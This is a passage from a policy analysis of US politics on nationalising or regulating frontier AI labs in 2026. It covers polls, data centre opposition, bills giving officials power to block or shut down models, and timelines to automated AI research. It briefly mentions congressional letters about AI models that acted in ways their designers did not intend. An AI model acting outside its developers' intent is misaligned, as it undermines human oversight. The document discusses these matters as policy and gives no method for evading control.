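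| Slower development | 64% say AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | Pauses, limits on large training runs | A single project meant to beat China |
| AI built by the state | More Democratic voters for than against (People's Policy Project) | Schneier's public labs, public data centres | Relying on private labs alone |

Aschenbrenner's project currently gets little support from any of these attitudes, because it would put AI under government control to build it faster and would pay the public no dividend. The Sanders plan fits public opinion better, though supporters who want the money could disagree with those who want a slowdown.

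### Whether anyone would vote on it

It is easy to tell a pollster that an issue matters. A Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll released in July 2026 reported that two-thirds of voters wanted the United States to slow down on AI, and that 53 per cent were more likely to support candidates who favoured doing so. Harbath found that 81 per cent of respondents thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Both polls raised AI before asking whether it mattered, and respondents did not have to give anything up by saying yes.

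Asking people to pick a single issue is a harder test of public concern, and the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) did this with 1,076 adults in July. The economy got 15 per cent and the war with Iran 10. Health care and immigration, which have dominated elections, got 5 per cent each. People would have to be very worried about AI for it to compete with the cost of living.

Jobs are the issue most likely to make AI compete with voters' other concerns, but many people think other people's jobs are at risk rather than their own. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (Verasight, 2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 adults in which 44.8 per cent saw no risk of losing their own job to AI and 7.8 per cent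 put the risk above half. Retired people account for some of this, as 71.7 per cent of those aged 65 and over saw no risk, compared with 27.4 per cent of those under 30. Working-class voters feel more at risk. The New Republic reports that 62 per cent of them worry about AI affecting their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them.

If many more people lost their jobs, the demand for a share of the profits could become much stronger, but it would not necessarily help either party. The AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties on AI, and 39 per cent did, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. In April, Fox News (2026) had reported 51 per cent for the Democrats and 46 per cent for the Republicans, so nearly everyone appeared to have picked a side.

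### The neighbours

People have already acted on one AI issue, data centres. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against nearby projects. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Some of those projects will go ahead later or somewhere else, so the totals overstate the lasting effect.

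In February 2026 about 300 people came to a London protest about AI itself, the largest so far by the campaign group PauseAI. In the same period more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, but this one drew on a much smaller population, and its signatories got what they wanted.

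Polls on local data centres vary more than the protests would suggest. In an Economist/YouGov poll cited in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026), 60 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community and 24 per cent said they would support one. But Navigator Research found 36 per cent in support, 32 per cent opposed and 32 per cent unsure, at a time when most people had heard little about the subject. A local dispute can quickly make people who live near a site aware of it.

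Wording also affects support for data centre policies. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, support exceeded opposition by 44 points for a message about building data centres while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share, but by only 4 points for one about slowing or stopping construction. Many people would apparently accept data centres if they did not have to pay for the electricity. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent chose blackouts and 21 per cent chose job losses.

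A government project would face the same local opposition. A data centre uses as much electricity and water, and makes as much noise, whether the Department of Energy or Microsoft owns it. A merger of the labs could avoid new construction at first by pooling chips that are already running. But to keep its head start, the merged project would soon need new sites in counties that had just spent months fighting other data centres.

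The government has some advantages over a private developer. It can generally build on federal land without permission from a local planning board, and it could subsidise the neighbours' electricity. Schneier and his co-author's plan for locally owned data centres might win over a town that would share in the income, though a town that owned a data centre could also refuse to expand it. Even a data centre on federal land needs power, and new transmission lines usually have to cross other people's property. If the federal government overrode local objections in the name of national security, residents who had been fighting Microsoft or Amazon would start blaming their member of Congress.

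## What elected officials want and what they could block

People who are angry about a data centre can vote against their member of Congress, but Congress has held few votes on AI by which to judge that member. The clearest vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

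The table therefore relies mostly on bills and public statements. These are weaker evidence than votes, because a member can sponsor a bill knowing it will not pass.

| Policy | Officials who have backed it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership with votes | Senator Sanders | Bill stuck in committee |
| Government stakes in labs | President Trump, in interviews | No published plan |
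| Power to block dangerous models | Representatives Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy; Senator Schiff | Two bills and a discussion draft |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Representative Lieu; Senator Kennedy | No law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Senator Sanders; Representative Casar | No law |
| Single government project | The USCC recommended something close to it | None of the leading bills would create one |
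| No mandatory rules | President Trump | Still the law, apart from emergency orders |

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, but he also wants to ban superintelligence. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new federal agency that would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that tried to evade the ban would face the "corporate death penalty". Sanders is the best-known supporter of public ownership in Congress, but he would almost certainly vote against Aschenbrenner's project because it is meant to build superintelligence.

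The milder bills have attracted members of both parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill in September. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators expected neither Kennedy's bill nor the Sanders ban to advance.

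### The White House

Trump has rejected mandatory AI rules more consistently than he has rejected public ownership. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Republican lawmakers repeatedly tried to restrain the industry over job losses and child safety, and the White House rebuffed them each time. Yet Trump has talked about taking shares in the labs, and his administration has twice used its powers against Anthropic.

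His officials disagree about how close the state should get to the companies. David Sacks has warned against fusing the two. Pete Hegseth wanted the final say over how the military uses a private company's model, and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department took two models off the market.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration has taken AI risks more seriously since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They add that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

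If that is right, the White House has little objection to controlling the labs, but it objects to a law that prescribes how. Trump can start or end a suspension or a deal for shares when he likes. A statute would bind him too, and give companies firmer grounds to sue.

Trump is also under pressure from his own supporters. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, has used his *War Room* show to attack AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of unelected technologists. Bannon and Sanders both oppose data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. Their shared opposition may help to stop a government project that needs new data centres, but it doesn't mean they would support the same owner.

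### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). They had 53 Senate seats on election night, with votes still being counted, and Hashim thought the next morning that they might reach 56 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

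People disagree about whether this was a vote on AI. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, thinks it was, and writes in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that a majority took a stand against the technology industry and its data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit his reading better, because few voters named AI as their main concern. Members who accept Haven's reading may still act on it.

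The plans Democrats announced after the election concern regulation and energy costs. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several of them. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, wants to protect consumers from energy costs linked to data centres. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that leave room for innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. None of these plans would have the state own or run a lab.

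Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the new majority can investigate, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees without passing anything. Lofgren and other senior Democrats wrote to five AI companies in October, asking about their security and about models that had acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to use subpoenas.

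This could also make a Trump-led project harder to start. Democrats have little reason to give several hundred billion dollars and control of the country's best models to a president they distrust. They might trust a president of their own party with more money and control, but one could not take office before January 2029.

### The bill that mentions nationalisation

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that refers to nationalising AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would direct officials to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. People sometimes attribute the phrase instead to a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

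The bill would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI, and developers could not deploy a system without taking part. The programme's tasks would include writing up nationalisation as one option among others, but Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a lab.

Another part of the bill, which may matter more, would let the department ask developers for their code, training data and model weights. A company that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. Government testers could therefore end up with copies of the weights while the companies stayed private. That would remove one practical obstacle to a government takeover, but it would also make the weights easier to steal.

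Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that, a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on one of their AI bills. The wording shows that at least one senator from each party was willing to put nationalisation in writing, though only as something to study.

### Three bills that would leave the labs private

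Most of the serious legislative effort has gone into an alternative to nationalisation, in which the government could block a dangerous model but would not own the company that built it. By early December, three proposals took this approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of the three proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had published seven weeks earlier, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.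 The original would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Policy Gradients explains that it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. The Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

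**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside the companies.

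**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published its draft text on 2 December, also according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before anyone, including the labs' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

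The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities or the resources used to build them. A lab with a model that can do nearly all AI research by itself might use it to build the next model instead of selling it, and a rule about releases would not cover that. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model before the lab used it, and CAISI could require people to keep overseeing the research. Hashim and colleagues think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

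A law like this would meet much of the demand for a takeover on safety grounds, since officials could stop a model without buying a company. It would do little to address other reasons for a takeover, such as Sanders's objection to profits going to private shareholders or Aschenbrenner's objection to a chief executive controlling a superintelligence.

The SAFE AI Act would also not settle the worry about concentrated power. It would give the power to block releases to the commerce secretary, who heads the department that switched off Fable 5 and whom the president can dismiss. But Congress would have written down the standards and procedures. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises companies due process and describes the emergency power as "targeted", for a "serious and immediate danger".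 A secretary who wanted to punish a lab for refusing a presidential demand would at least have to claim that its model met that test.

All of these proposals, like the Sanders bill, will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

### Where a takeover could fail

Several groups could block a bill to buy the labs or to pay for a government project.

**The Senate.** A minority of senators can block most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats would need four Republicans if they held 56 seats, or seven if they held 53. Tax and spending measures can instead pass by a simple majority in a special budget bill, and Sanders could argue that his levy on shares is a tax. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. That would probably rule out the board seats and voting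 rights, so the public would get the money but no control over the companies.

**The president.** Trump can veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Congress can override him with two-thirds of each chamber, which would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 32 House Republicans and between 11 and 14 Republican senators. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence programmes. That might work for rules on testing, but a clause nationalising OpenAI would be much harder to include.

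Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him away from regulation. Hashim expects a law tougher than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He wants such a law, and he made this guess the morning after the election. By early December, there was no sign that Trump had changed his mind.

**Appropriations.** A president who wanted his own AI project would need Congress to fund it. Just paying Anthropic's bills for the coming year would take about $70 billion. Congress usually lets the Pentagon shift several billion dollars a year between accounts without a new law, which would cover about a month of those bills. Congress could also forbid agencies to spend anything on taking over a lab. Trump could veto the spending bill that contained the ban, but that could cause a government shutdown.

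Judges would probably stop a seizure by executive order, as they stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, but they would be much less likely to stop a takeover that Congress had approved and funded.

A governor can't veto a federal project, but states and towns influence where data centres go and how they get power. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres. The incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new ones. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, a merged project would soon struggle to keep growing. Senators who voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI rules might be reluctant to defend a federal project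 that overrode local limits on data centres.

### Company money

Haven thinks the main threat to any strong AI law is both parties' habit of giving in to technology companies. Legislators want the industry's money and access, and they take seriously its warnings that regulation will damage the economy and national security. She expects the companies to work hard to win Democrats back.

AI companies and their backers have plenty to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports politicians who favour AI rules. Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, according to the technology journalist Casey Newton. For comparison, advertising in the Texas Senate race came to nearly $590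 million, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

Newton wrote that Musk and the pro-AI groups got almost nothing for their money. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favour AI safety did well. Hashim concludes that members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's money. He may be right, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night, including in Kansas. The result doesn't show that the same money would fail in a close election, or that members will ignore it when they write the details of a bill.

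Companies can also influence a law by drafting it. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

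A lab that tries to soften a testing rule would presumably fight nationalisation much harder. Shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI hold shares worth nearly $3.5 trillion at early December prices, and the labs' suppliers have contracts to protect. But the industry might not act together. OpenAI has already offered the public a small stake, and a lab running out of money might lobby for a government rescue.

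### What a president can do alone

Congress can stop the government from buying a frontier AI company much more easily than from controlling one. The Trump administration needed no new law to act against Anthropic or to persuade six companies to accept outside auditors.

A president could probably also get some shares without Congress, if companies offered them in return for permits, contracts or lighter regulation. Voters might never learn what a company got in exchange.

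Trump has got round Congress's control of spending before. In 2019 it refused to give him all the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency and redirected more than $6 billion from other programmes, mostly military ones. Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency, but he vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. The same method would pay for a small, secret AI effort or a few months of computing, but not for a lab.

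To merge the labs, own them or pay for their next models, a president would need either Congress or companies that wanted to cooperate.

### Eighteen months

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Regulators need about that long to hire staff, write standards and consult the companies.

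The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a great deal. It put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

If Trump signed the bill on 31 March 2027, which would be very quick, most of the rules would start at the end of September 2028, nine months after the end of 2027, the year in which the forecasters expect the AI. For the rules to be in force by the end of 2027, the bill would have had to become law by the end of June 2026, five months before its sponsors published a draft. The next president would take office less than four months after the rules began, and a new commerce secretary would then apply them.

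The forecast date could easily be too early. It rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and the same group expected slower progress only months earlier. If the AI arrives in 2029 instead, the regulator would be operating only just in time.

A delay could prevent nationalisation. If nothing terrible happens before the regulator opens, officials will have a cheaper way to stop a dangerous model, and Congress will have less reason to spend trillions of dollars buying its maker. Some members would decide that the problem was already being handled. The labs may also become more valuable and sign more contracts in the meantime, which would make them harder to buy.

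Suppose a lab automates its research in late 2027 and one of its models causes a disaster. The SAFE AI Act would be law, but its evaluators would not yet be inside the lab and its safety standards would not yet apply. Members of Congress would want a measure that could take effect that week. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition to AI regulation. A crisis could also build support for nationalisation, particularly if the president asked for it.

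The financial crisis of 2008 shows how quickly the usual obstacles can be overcome. On 16 September, without a vote in Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80 per cent. Four days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets, which would have barred courts from reviewing the treasury secretary's decisions. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, then passed an amended bill on 3 October after share prices plunged.

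A healthy lab would resist more than AIG did, since AIG was about to collapse and needed the money. Congress has since barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to rescue a single company. The speed is the more relevant part of the precedent. Members of Congress had less than two weeks to turn the executive's three-page draft into a law with some oversight.

Congress could prepare for this by deciding in advance who would oversee a nationalised lab, who could use its models and when the government would have to give it back. It could begin with the study in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. An emergency halt would also give officials some time to decide what to do with the company after stopping the model. But it would not stop Chinese developers, and if they were only a few months behind, the president would have a reason to restart the work under his own control.
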